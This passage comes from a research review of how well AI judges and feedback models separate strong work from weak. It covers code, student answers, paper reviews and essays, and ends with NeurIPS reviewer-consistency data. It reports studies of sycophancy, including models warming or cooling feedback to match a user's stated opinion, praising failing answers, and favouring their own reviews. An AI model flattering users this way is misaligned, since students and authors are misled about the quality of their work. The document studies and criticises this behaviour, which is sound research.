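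METR used that 68% as the baseline for human work. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the model-written changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other code or did not fix the original problem, so the tests had missed functional faults as well as poor quality.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may write better code. The models also had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as human developers usually do. Even so, when a judge is tested against labels from a test suite, it can get a perfect score and still accept many changes that a maintainer would reject.

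*MathlibPR* (2026) tested whether models can predict maintainers' decisions, using the history of Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics. Models and agents had to judge whether code that already built successfully was ready to merge. None could do so reliably, even with more context or access to the whole project.

The models may still recognise good code, because merge decisions also depend on other things. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 659,501 pull requests in which an author's earlier contact with the project raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 fixes involving AI agents and found that some went unmerged because of workflow or timing. A model that reads only the code can't predict those decisions, however well it recognises quality.

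## Does the written feedback change with the quality of the work?

Most of the tests so far used a model's scores, choices or verdicts. People who ask for feedback usually get comments as well, and these can reveal more or less about the quality of the work than the score does. A judge can give two proposals a 7 but point out a fatal flaw in only one of them. It can also give one essay an 8 and another a 3, yet describe both as thoughtful work that needs more detail.

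### Comments on strong and weak exam answers

Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026), in *Beyond Score Accuracy*, compared models' comments with instructors' comments on 3,041 answers that 79 students gave to 50 questions in computer science and software engineering courses at a Spanish university. Instructors had graded each answer from 0 to 10 and written a comment. Three inexpensive models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen-flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) did the same, with the instructor's ideal answer for reference.

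The models' scores correlated with the instructors' grades at 0.79 to 0.82, so the scores separated strong answers from weak ones fairly well. The comments were less useful for telling them apart.

| Share of comments that... | Instructors, all answers | Instructors, answers graded 0–2 | Models, all answers | Models, answers graded 0–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise something | 63.7% | 22.6% | 78–87% | 47–57% |
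| Point out a misconception | 15.0% | 31.5% | 5–7% | 5–7% |
| Suggest an improvement | 15.8% | 3.3% | 75–92% | 60–77% |

Instructors and models differed most clearly in how often they pointed out misconceptions. Instructors did so twice as often in the weakest answers as in answers overall, while the models rarely did so at any level of quality. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models mostly check which points an answer covers and seldom explain what a student has misunderstood. The models' sub-scores didn't make up for this. They correlated with each other at 0.82 to 0.99, so they hardly showed which part of an answer was weak.

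The results on praise are more mixed. The models praised about half of the weakest answers and most of the others, so praise was rarer when the work was bad. But praise for half of the weakest answers could easily mislead a failing student. Based on the shares in the table, an answer that a model didn't praise was two to four times as likely as an average answer to have a grade of 0 to 2. An answer that an instructor didn't praise was about twice as likely to have a grade in that range.

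Tone follows a similar pattern. Zhao and colleagues measured it with software that scores comments from −1 to 1 by counting positive and negative words. Instructors' comments averaged −0.07 for the weakest answers and 0.45 for those graded 8 to 10. The models' comments averaged between 0.17 and 0.26 for the weakest answers and between 0.37 and 0.40 across all answers, a difference of at least 0.11. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless describe the models' tone as uniformly positive, with minimal variation between grades.

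These comments therefore seem lenient as well as compressed. A student who reads only one has no way of knowing that faint praise from these models is a bad sign, though someone who read hundreds could learn this. The admissions experiments described earlier suggest that people correct too little for leniency even when they know the averages.

The length of the feedback had very little to do with the quality of the work. The models wrote 23 to 28 words on average, regardless of how well the student had done. Instructors averaged 59 words and wrote slightly more about better answers, with a correlation of 0.17.

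### More explanation for students who struggle

*Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) gives clearer evidence that model feedback adapts to performance. The study used a practice statistics exam that 70 students took at the University of Munich. A 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote the feedback, using the correct solutions and the marking guidelines. The researchers then classified the content of 276 comments on four of the questions.

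Students who got no points on a question received explanations of the underlying concept and advice on checking their work much more often than students who got full marks. They also received much less praise, even though the platform's instructions to the model called for consistently positive, motivating language.

Praise became rarer for weak answers both here and in the Spanish results, so the two fit together better than they first seem to. The exam was also a fairly easy test of whether the model could tell strong work from weak, because the model had the solutions and right and wrong answers are easier to tell apart than good and excellent essays.

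The amount of explanation didn't reliably reflect performance either. When asked to select the measures of central tendency, several students chose the mean and the median but missed the mode. One of them received definitions of all three measures, while another was told only which options were right and wrong, with a reminder to check every option.

Feedback was also less accurate on wrong answers, where students needed it most. Herklotz and colleagues found errors in 7% of the 2,389 comments from the exam. Calculated from their figures, the error rate was about 11% for comments on wrong answers and under 3% for comments on correct ones.

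### Strengths and weaknesses in paper reviews

*Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) had five models review 1,683 ICLR and NeurIPS submissions on which the human reviewers largely agreed. The study sorted the papers into good, borderline and weak, and used software to count the scientific terms in each section of a review, such as the names of methods, tasks and metrics. The table shows the average counts for ICLR 2025.

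| Reviewer and section | Good papers | Borderline papers | Weak papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, strengths | 6.04 | 4.46 | 3.47 |
| Human, weaknesses | 9.12 | 11.20 | 13.68 |
| GPT-4o, strengths | 6.99 | 7.29 | 7.28 |
| GPT-4o, weaknesses | 3.70 | 3.87 | 3.91 |

Human reviewers used about 1.5 times as many terms in the weaknesses section as in the strengths section for good papers, and about four times as many for weak papers. GPT-4o used about half as many terms for weaknesses as for strengths, whether the paper was good or weak. Li and colleagues report similar trends for the other models, all of which are now old.

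The counts are only a rough guide to content. A reviewer who writes that the main theorem is false makes a devastating criticism in few terms. The comparison also favours the human reviewers, because their own ratings determined which papers counted as good or weak, and a reviewer who gives a low rating will write more about weaknesses. But that advantage can't explain why GPT-4o's counts barely changed with paper quality.

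Some models also endorse papers so often that the endorsement means little. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) counted phrases such as "highly recommend" and "significant contribution" in reviews of ICLR papers. They appeared in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model, 21 of 50 by a Qwen model and 16 of 50 by a GPT model, compared with 44 of 192 human reviews. Stock phrases helped to separate applicants in the reference letters discussed earlier, but they can do little to separate strong papers from weak ones when they appear in 94% of reviews, as they did with the Llama model.

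In *PRISM*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) examined the flaws that human and automated reviewers found in 600 recent conference papers. For each paper, they pooled the flaws that any reviewer had raised, kept those that a model could confirm in the text, and calculated the share that each reviewer had caught. Human reviewers caught a larger share of the critical flaws in rejected papers than in accepted ones, by about five percentage points. The five automated systems showed no significant difference. Phan and colleagues conclude that the automated systems apply largely the same standard whatever a paper's merit.

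A system that catches the same share of critical flaws in every paper can still separate strong papers from weak ones. If it catches 60%, it will list three flaws in a paper that has five and six in a paper that has ten. Reviewer2, the best system for finding flaws, caught 64% of the critical ones, compared with 31% for human reviews, so its comments may be quite informative if weaker papers have more critical flaws. Counting the confirmed flaws in each review would test this more directly. The human result is also partly circular, because the conferences used those reviews when deciding which papers to reject.

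### Similar comments on different essays

*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compared comments from six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with 3,021 comments by 61 experienced teachers on 448 school essays. Mechanical fixes, such as spelling corrections, appeared in 73% of the models' comments and 48% of the teachers'. The models were less likely than the teachers to ask students to interpret their ideas, connect different parts of the essay or evaluate their own choices.

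The models' comments also resembled each other more than the teachers' comments did, scoring 27 to 50% higher on a measure of similarity in meaning. The gap widened to between 48 and 59% when Tan and colleagues put placeholders in place of quotations from the essays and suggested wording. Much of the apparent variety in the models' feedback therefore came from these quotations and suggestions.

This shows that the models give a narrow range of advice, but not whether they can tell good essays from bad ones. The study didn't compare strong and weak essays, and even a narrow range of comments could separate them if weak essays received more corrections.

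Comments can also be more varied without being more informative. When Tan and colleagues trained two small models on the teachers' comments, the models generated more questions than the teachers had asked. Many were stock questions, such as "Why is this relevant?", that fit almost any sentence.

Comments can be useful even if they don't separate strong work from weak. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), models wrote data science projects and other models graded them. GPT-6 Luna's projects averaged 78% without feedback and 87% with it. Claude Opus 5.5's, which had little room to improve, went from 93% to 94%. The feedback seems to have helped some of the writers, but giving them the same good checklist for every project might have helped too.

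### Flattery

One reason for generous comments is sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter users or agree with them when an independent judgement would be more useful. Training on human approval could encourage this if people like being flattered. In experiments on personal advice, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants preferred a flattering model and trusted it more.

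The most direct way to test for flattery is to keep the work the same and change only what the user says about it. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) did this with GPT-5.4-mini's feedback on arguments, mathematical work and poems. GPT-4o compared the feedback on each piece with and without a statement from the user. The table shows how often the feedback was more positive with the statement, leaving out ties. If the statement had no effect, the figure would be about 50%.

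| The user's statement | Model without special instructions | Model told to put accuracy before agreement |
|---|---|---|
| "I really like" | 94.7% | 65.2% |
| "I wrote" | 79.5% | 64.4% |
| "I did not write" | 45.6% | 48.0% |
| "I really dislike" | 2.2% | 7.1% |

None of these changes can reflect quality, because the work was identical. Telling the model to prioritise accuracy greatly reduced the effect of users saying they liked the work, but did little to reduce the effect of users saying they disliked it. A writer who criticises a good draft out of modesty may therefore get harsher feedback than it deserves, even from a model told to be objective.

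The percentages show how often the feedback changed, but not by how much. Small changes in almost every comment would produce the same figures as large ones, so we can't tell from them whether a confident author of a weak poem would get warmer feedback than a doubtful author of a strong one.

Information about the author can also change the feedback. *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) gave four older models, including GPT-4o, the same 600 school essays with different descriptions of the student. The models used words such as "great", "excellent" and "powerful" more often for students described as Black than for students described as White, and words such as "unclear" and "evidence" less often.

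Feedback on the same essays also varied with how the student's ability was described in the prompt. Tan and colleagues identified 20 words, including "spelling", "error" and "unclear", that were typical of feedback to students described as low achievers. These made up about 13% of the relevant words for students described as not meeting the class's standards, and about 6% for those described as exceeding them.

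The researchers report that such descriptions often had about ten times as much effect on these word counts as the real characteristics of the student or the essay, including its score. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers chose words whose counts changed with the descriptions. Words chosen to separate good essays from bad ones might have shown a larger effect of quality. Even so, a teacher who tells a model that a student is struggling may get a comment that largely repeats this information.

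Models don't always endorse flawed work when the user sounds confident. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Furtmann and Gerard, 2026) tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic on ten excerpts from medical research methods, each with one serious flaw, and on ten corrected versions. It also varied how confident and expert the user claimed to be. The models endorsed a flawed excerpt in only 3 of 2,100 responses, and claims of confidence or authority did not make this more likely.

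But the models also criticised many of the corrected excerpts. Anthropic's recommended major revision in 14.5% of responses to them, and OpenAI's in 48.8%. As with the code reviewers that rejected most programs, a low rate of false praise doesn't by itself show that a model can tell strong work from weak.

The type of request may explain why flattery seems so much stronger in the first experiment. Furtmann and Gerard asked for a structured verdict on whether the methods were sound, while Naveed and Fain measured how positive the comments were. A model could give the same verdict in warmer words. The tests also used different models and kinds of work, so this is only one possible explanation.

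Recent models vary widely in how much they defer to users. *Pander Score* (2026) measured how far a model's stated belief in a claim moves towards the user's view. Among the leading models of mid-2026, scores in ordinary conversation ranged from about zero for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10 in Anthropic's own audits of unprompted excessive praise, agreement or apology. The low scores are good signs, but a model that never flatters could still write the same lukewarm comment about every draft.

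### Whether encouragement helps

A teacher may have good reasons to praise weak work, since a student who feels humiliated may stop trying. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models' Educational Feedback in Higher Education*, Agostini and Picasso (2026) include motivation and self-esteem among the things good feedback should support. But they also note that praise usually contains little information, and they cite the education researchers Hattie and Timperley, who argue that generic praise distracts students from the task.

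Naveed and Fain tested whether a more flattering model leads to better or worse writing. They had 198 people each draft two emails, get feedback from one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, and revise. One version prioritised accuracy, one had no special instructions, one was mildly flattering, and one was strongly flattering. The emails, which a model graded from 0 to 5, improved by 0.24 to 0.34 points on average, and their final quality did not differ significantly between the versions.

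This is weak evidence that flattery is harmless. Compared with the standard version, the accuracy-focused version could plausibly have changed final quality by anywhere from −0.13 to +0.18 points. The upper end of that range is more than half of the typical improvement, so the study could have missed a useful benefit. The emails were also simple, and flattery might do more harm to a writer with a seriously flawed thesis. But the results give no sign that the flattering versions helped people write better.

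Candour seemed to make the model less popular. In a separate study, 200 people discussed policy questions with the same four versions. They gave the accuracy-focused version an average of 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly flattering one. Since the instructions changed both the model's tone and its willingness to disagree, we don't know which change people disliked.

The experiments on personal advice separated tone from content more clearly. The Decoder, describing the version published in *Science*, reports that the researchers compared a warm, human-sounding style with a neutral, machine-like one and found no significant effect on whether participants thought they were at fault in a conflict or were willing to resolve it. This suggests that the harm came mainly from what the model told people rather than how warmly it spoke. Feedback on an essay is different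 from advice about a conflict, but a similar distinction may apply.

Suppose a student hands in an essay that would fail. A model could write, "You have chosen a good topic, and adding more detail would make your argument even stronger." It could also write, "You have chosen a good topic, but this draft would not pass yet because it never answers the question. Start by stating your answer in the first paragraph." Both comments are kind, but the student would learn only from the second that the essay would fail.

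## Why do model scores bunch together, and what spreads them usefully?

A model judge can give every piece of work in a group the same score. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, GPT-5 graded reviews of 50 ICLR papers on five scales from 1 to 5. It gave all 50 of its own reviews a 5 for understanding, coverage, evidence and constructiveness. Human reviews averaged between 2.5 and 3.5 on those four scales, and their scores varied.

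A scale that stops at 5 can't show which of those 50 reviews was best. GPT-5 may also have favoured its own writing. But the upper limit can't fully explain the bunching, because all 50 reviews got exactly 4 for conciseness, where scores could have been higher or lower.

### Coarse scales

The simplest explanation for bunched scores is that the judge has too few ratings to choose from. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open-weight judges on 5,000 prompts. Each prompt came with two answers, and GPT-4's preference between them was the reference label. The judges rated each answer alone, once from 1 to 5 and once from 1 to 10.

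Averaged over the 12 judges, the finer scale reduced ties from 53% of pairs to 36%. But accuracy, counting each tie as half correct, rose only from 60.4% to 61.0%. For every nine more pairs the judges ordered correctly, they ordered about eight more incorrectly. The finer scale mostly replaced ties with guesses, although it helped some judges, such as Llama 3 70B, whose accuracy rose from 71% to 75%.

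Other studies also find that changing the scale has small or mixed effects. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six models and 12 graduate students scored 150 items on three scales, with fractions allowed. Agreement between the models' average and the students' average, where 1 is perfect, was 0.853 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.805 on 0 to 10 and 0.840 on 0 to 100. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) found that finer scales cut the average error from 0.55 to 0.44 points on a seven-point scale. Both measures also count a judge's overall harshness against it, so neither shows whether the judges ranked the items better.

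A judge may also leave the extra steps unused, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did when Akarajaradwong and colleagues let it give half-points to Thai bar exam answers.

### Judging each piece alone

Girrbach and colleagues suggest that models give generous ratings because most answers seem strong in isolation. In *You're Hired* (2026), a model interviewed ten candidate models and gave each 9 or 9.5 out of 10, although their answers visibly differed in quality. The remedy was to show the interviewer all the transcripts side by side and tell it to differentiate between candidates unless their answers were indistinguishable.

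An instruction like that will spread the scores whether or not the judge can see real differences, much as a grade cap does. Landesberg's experiment, described earlier, is better evidence that scoring answers separately hides differences a model can detect, because GPT-5 usually picked the better of two answers it had scored equally.

### Training on human approval

People who rate things often avoid the ends of a scale. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, suggest that models may learn this habit from training on human approval. They had several models score 597 clock drawings from a test for cognitive impairment, from 0 (unrecognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The models gave too few 0s and 5s.

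Any imperfect judge would make some errors towards the middle, since a wrong score for a drawing that deserves a 0 can only be too high. But GPT-5 erred towards the middle in 34.0% of its scores, compared with 25.6% for the best image model trained on such drawings.

GPT-5 seems to have had different problems at the two ends of the scale. At the bottom, it seems to have avoided 0s, since it rarely gave them but was usually right when it did. It gave a 0 to 34 of the 97 drawings that deserved one and to only 2 of the 100 that deserved a 1. At the top, it apparently couldn't tell drawings that deserved a 5 from those that deserved a 4. It gave a 5 to 22 of the 100 drawings in the first group and 26 of the 100 in the second. Zhang and colleagues think GPT-5 avoided 5s too, since it was clearly able to give them, but a judge that only avoided 5s would still give more of them to the drawings that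 deserved them.

Testing whether approval training causes compression would require comparing the same model before and after that training. This is difficult because, as *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) points out, the untrained versions of the models it tested can't follow a rubric. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, avoided this problem by reading the probability that a model would choose story A or story B. In two families of small models, training made the judges more sensitive to the stories' length and order. The judges only chose between stories, so the experiment doesn't show whether training compresses scores. Approval training remains a plausible cause, but none of these studies tested it directly.

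### Work that the judge could not do itself

A judge that can't tell right answers from wrong ones has little basis for scoring them differently. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a judge's own knowledge matters. Experts marked 1,200 model answers to questions in finance, mathematics and reasoning as right or wrong. Five models then judged pairs containing one right and one wrong answer. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa.

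| What GPT-4o received | Questions it could answer itself | Questions it got wrong itself |
|---|---|---|
| No reference answer | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer as the reference | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer as the reference | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The questions that GPT-4o got wrong may have been harder to judge for other reasons. But giving it an expert's answer removed most of the gap on those questions, so missing knowledge was probably the main problem. The other four judges also agreed less with the experts on questions they couldn't answer. All five models are now old, and newer ones could presumably answer more of these questions, but they may have the same problem with harder ones.

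The judges in this study gave verdicts rather than scores, so the study doesn't directly measure how scores bunch together. It is probably still relevant, because a judge that can't check the substance of an answer relies on qualities such as fluency, which most model answers share, and so would give those answers similar scores.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that individual human raters placed 25.4% of essay ratings at levels 4 and 5, while none of five judges based on a model called Jev placed more than 9.3% of its ratings for any trait that high. The paper notes that more than one cause could produce this pattern.

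### Stretching the scale adds no information

To help someone choose between works, a remedy has to add information about which is better. Making the scores look more varied is not enough. Suppose a tester replaces every score x with a new score f(x), using any rule that gives higher scores higher new values. Then

f(x) > f(y) exactly when x > y, and f(x) = f(y) exactly when x = y

Stretching scores over a wider range doesn't change AUC, which depends only on which piece in each pair scores higher and which pairs tie. Turning scores of 6, 7, 7 and 8 into 1, 5, 5 and 10 makes the judge seem more decisive, but the middle two pieces still tie. Breaking the tie at random wouldn't help either.

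A harsher prompt that takes two points off every score doesn't separate strong work from weak work any better, because the gaps between scores stay the same. Sunkavalli's corrections based on anchor essays, described earlier, have the same limit.

A harsher prompt rarely changes every score by the same rule, so it could improve the ranking or make it worse. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Overton had GPT-OSS 120B rate explanations written by four models, including itself, on nine criteria. Telling the judge to be "harsh, but fair" lowered the scores and spread them out. The study had no human ratings of the explanations, so the wider spread doesn't show that the judge got better at telling strong explanations from weak ones.

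The new order gives some reason for doubt. Averaged over the nine criteria, GPT-OSS's own explanations fell from second place to last, below those of Gemma 3, which Overton had included as a weak model for comparison. Most of the drop came from coherence, where GPT-OSS fell from 4.86 to 3.63 out of 5 while the other three models lost about half a point or less.

Prompts can also change the kind of mistakes a judge makes without making it more accurate. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten recent models check 600 answers to difficult exam questions against the correct answers. Detailed prompts reduced the share of errors that were wrongful acceptances by 28.9 percentage points, but accuracy hardly changed.

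### Scores from the model's probabilities

A model's written rating leaves out information that the model has already calculated. Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before writing each one, the model gives every possible token a probability. A tester with access to these probabilities can use them to calculate a finer score:

1. Ask the model for a rating from 1 to 10 and nothing else.
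2. Read the probability of each of the ten ratings at the point where the model would write its answer.
3. If the ten probabilities add up to less than 1, divide each by their total.
4. Multiply each rating by its probability and add the results.

As a formula, where p(i) is the probability of rating i,

score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + ... + 10 × p(10)

Suppose a judge's most likely rating for each of two proposals is 7. For the first, the probabilities are 0.1 for a 6, 0.6 for a 7 and 0.3 for an 8. For the second, they are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The weighted scores are

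- first proposal: 6 × 0.1 + 7 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.3 = 7.2
- second proposal: 6 × 0.3 + 7 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.1 = 6.8

Both proposals were rated 7, so no rule applied to those ratings alone could have separated them. The weighted scores can separate them because they also use the probabilities of the ratings that the model didn't choose. *TrustJudge* (2025) makes the general point that very different sets of probabilities can have the same most likely rating, so reporting only that rating discards the difference.

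Girrbach and colleagues used ten collections of answer pairs to test whether the extra information reflects quality, with fewer judges than the 12 in their study of ties. The table shows average accuracy for four of the judges, with ties between whole-number ratings broken at random.

| Judge | Whole-number rating, 1 to 10 | Probability-weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% |
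| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% |

The first three judges improved by 4 to 6 percentage points. Their correlations with ratings by people and GPT-4 hardly changed, so they mostly got better at ordering close answers. In a harder test, the judges ranked 22 models' answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Llama's rank correlation with GPT-5-mini rose from 0.30 to 0.45, although this measures agreement with another model rather than with people.

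The method can also fail badly. On that ranking test, Qwen's correlation fell from 0.40 to −0.15, so its weighted scores tended to put the answers in the wrong order. Another judge, Prometheus, didn't follow the prompt and gave no usable probabilities. A small classifier trained on Qwen's internal activity reached 78% on the answer pairs, so that activity contained useful information missing from Qwen's rating probabilities.

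Asking a model for an explanation before its rating can reduce the benefit of averaging the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that after step-by-step reasoning, models often put most of the probability on one rating, so the weighted score was close to that rating. Weighted scores often worked better without the reasoning. If a provider doesn't reveal the probabilities, averaging many separate ratings of the same piece approximates the weighted score, as long as the model's settings allow its ratings to vary.

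### Turning comparisons into a ranking

Pairwise judging can also reveal differences that separate scores hide, but a list of winners and losers isn't yet a ranking. The Bradley–Terry model converts one into the other. It gives each piece i a strength sᵢ and assumes that

chance that i beats j = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

Suppose a judge prefers essay A to essay B in 10 of 15 comparisons, and B to essay C in 10 of 15. The strengths that make these results most likely are 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, since 4/(4 + 2) and 2/(2 + 1) are both two-thirds. The model then predicts that A would beat C in 4/(4 + 1) = 80% of comparisons, although the judge never compared the two.

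If the judge also compared A and C and preferred C in 10 out of 15 comparisons, its preferences would be circular. Each essay would have 15 wins and 15 losses, and the Bradley–Terry model would give all three the same strength. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so 40, 20 and 10 would fit the first set of results as well as 4, 2 and 1. The ranking therefore can't show whether even the best essay deserves to pass.

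Comparing proposals in pairs quickly becomes expensive as their number grows. Scoring 100 proposals separately takes 100 requests, but comparing every pair in both orders takes 9,900. Testers can save money by comparing only some of the pairs and using a statistical model to estimate the other results, provided that the comparisons connect all the proposals, directly or through other proposals.

Judges need to compare each pair in both orders because many favour one position. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 336 pairs of translations that people had rated as equally good. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the first translation 385 times and the second 287 times. When the prompt allowed ties, it chose the first 220 times, the second 199 times and a tie 253 times.

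Stronger judges are less affected by answer order. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), reversing the order changed 32% of verdicts from a very small Qwen model and 12 to 15% of verdicts from MiniMax models. Repeating the comparison in the same order won't reveal this bias because, as *Reliability without Validity* notes, a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent.

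Allowing ties creates another difficulty, because their frequency depends on the prompt. Three slightly different prompts led Gemini to declare a tie in 12%, 21% and 38% of judgments on the same translations. Dadkhahi and colleagues deal with this by using an extension of Bradley–Terry that includes ties. If u measures how strongly the votes favour the first answer and η how common ties are, then

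- chance that the first wins = eᵘ / (eᵘ + e⁻ᵘ + e^η)
- chance that the second wins = e⁻ᵘ / (eᵘ + e⁻ᵘ + e^η)
- chance of a tie = e^η / (eᵘ + e⁻ᵘ + e^η)

In one study, researchers asked the judge about each pair several times and used human-labelled examples to learn how the votes relate to the right answer. Unlike a majority vote, this method treats a 9–0 result as stronger evidence than 5–4. Mistaking a win for a tie counted as an error of 1, and choosing the wrong winner counted as 2. With 12 votes per pair on a test of factual accuracy, the average error was 0.45, compared with 0.65 for a majority vote. Some of that improvement may come from learning how often the labels contain ties, which wouldn't help a funder who has to choose one proposal.

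### Examples, reference answers and rubrics

Scored examples show a judge how to use the scale. Zhang and colleagues gave 30 scored clock drawings to GPT-5, five for each score from 0 to 5. With these examples, GPT-5 correctly gave a 5 to 52% of the best drawings, up from 22%, but it still scored nearly half of them too low. The share of the worst drawings that it correctly gave a 0 rose less, from 35% to 41%. The average error fell from 0.67 to 0.56 points, so the examples did more than raise every score.

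A reference answer gives the judge knowledge it may not have. In Krumdick and colleagues' experiments, a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, could judge better with an expert's answer than GPT-4o could without one. But the reference has to be correct. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' overall agreement with experts was 0.46 without a reference, 0.69 with an expert's answer and 0.21 with a version the researchers edited to be wrong. An unrelated reference did not lower overall agreement, which was 0.50.

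Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 reference answers supplied with MT-Bench and found that 15 were wrong or had faulty reasoning. People don't have to write every reference themselves, because GPT-4o's answers worked nearly as well as the experts' (0.61) once a person had confirmed they were correct. Essays and proposals may have no single correct answer to supply.

Detailed rubrics seem to help most when the criteria are unclear. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared a minimal prompt with one that explained each rating and included examples. With the detailed prompt, agreement with people rose from 0.910 to 0.941 on toxicity but hardly changed on positive or negative sentiment, where it was already 0.96. Because that prompt added both instructions and examples, the comparison doesn't show how much the rubric alone contributed. In *You're Hired*, the candidates' scores had bunched at 9 and 9.5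 even though the interviewer already had a rubric describing the scale.

### Panels of judges

A panel can cancel out the mistakes of individual judges only if they make different ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimated how strongly votes were correlated within panels from the same model family. The correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 panels and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax panels. If ρ is the correlation between votes, k votes are worth about as much as

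k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Five votes with a correlation of 0.95 are therefore worth 1.04 independent votes, and five with a correlation of 0.7 are worth 1.3.

Mixing model families should help more, but models from different companies can still share weaknesses. Li and colleagues' panel had six models from six developers. Its average scores agreed closely with the students' scores on how similar two sentences were (agreement of 0.905, using the 0 to 5 scale), but much less on the quality of chatbot answers (0.517).

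Changing how the panel votes can help when all its members are lenient. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested judges on model-written feedback about 366 incorrect student programs. The judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote does little here because most of the panel misses the same errors. Letting a minority of judges veto the feedback worked better, but it couldn't catch errors that every judge missed.

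A statistical correction based on a small set of human labels did better still, estimating the share of valid feedback to within 1.2%. That would help a school choose a feedback tool, but it wouldn't help a student know whether a particular comment was wrong, because the correction adjusts the overall estimate without changing the judges' verdicts on individual comments.

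## Where can a trustworthy ranking of the work come from?

A tester needs reference labels to tell whether a new prompt, a finer scale or a panel has improved a judge. Those labels usually come from expert panels, later outcomes, objective checks, or versions of the work made worse on purpose.

| Source of labels | What it measures | Main noise | Cost | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Overall opinion of qualified people | Personal taste | Hours of expert time per piece | Tastes that the experts share |
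| Later outcome | What happened to the work | Luck and outside events | Years of waiting | Popular topics do better, and rejected work often has no outcome |
| Objective check | Whether the work has one specific property | Gaps in the check | A lot to set up, little to repeat | Leaves out whatever nobody can compute |
| Versions made worse | Whether a judge responds to a known fault | Edits that do no harm, or unintended harm | Minutes of computing, plus human checking | Over-represents faults that are easy to plant |

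### Two committees for the same papers

The machine learning conference NeurIPS has twice tested how consistently its reviewers judge papers. In 2014 it sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021), written by the experiment's organisers, reports results for 166 papers. Both committees accepted 22 papers and both rejected 101, but they disagreed about the other 43, or 26%. Only about half of the papers that one committee accepted were also accepted by the other. Because so few papers were accepted, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 62%.

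NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers and got similar results (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). The committees disagreed on 23.0% of papers, compared with 35.1% if they had accepted papers at random at the same rate. One committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted. The 23.0% figure counts 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews as agreements, and excluding them raises disagreement to 26.6%. The committees agreed least about the best work. One chose 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other chose 25, but only three were on both lists.

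This much noise limits how well any judge can appear to perform. A model that behaved exactly like one of the 2021 committees would have an accuracy of 77.0% when tested against the other committee's decisions, while a judge that rejected every paper would score 77.3%. The two differ on Youden's J, where the model would score 0.34 and the judge that rejected everything would score 0, but a J of 0.34 means an AUC of only 0.67. A tester who didn't know how often the committees disagreed might dismiss a judge that was as good as a NeurIPS committee.

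The limit also applies to scores. The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.586 after discussion. By the earlier formula for noisy labels, a judge that knew every paper's quality exactly would correlate with one committee's scores at about 0.77. Assuming bell curves, that judge would put 78% of pairs in the same order as the committee, and a second committee would put 70% in the same order. A model that reaches 70% therefore has only about 8 points left to gain.

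Much of the disagreement comes from differences of opinion. Cortes and Lawrence used a statistical model to split each 2014 score into the paper's quality as reviewers in general saw it, the reviewer's usual severity, and the reviewer's personal view of that paper. After they removed severity, personal views made up half of the remaining variation. In 2021, when two committees reached different decisions on a paper, organisers asked the senior members responsible to look at the other committee's reviews. In 48% of the answers, they said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement.

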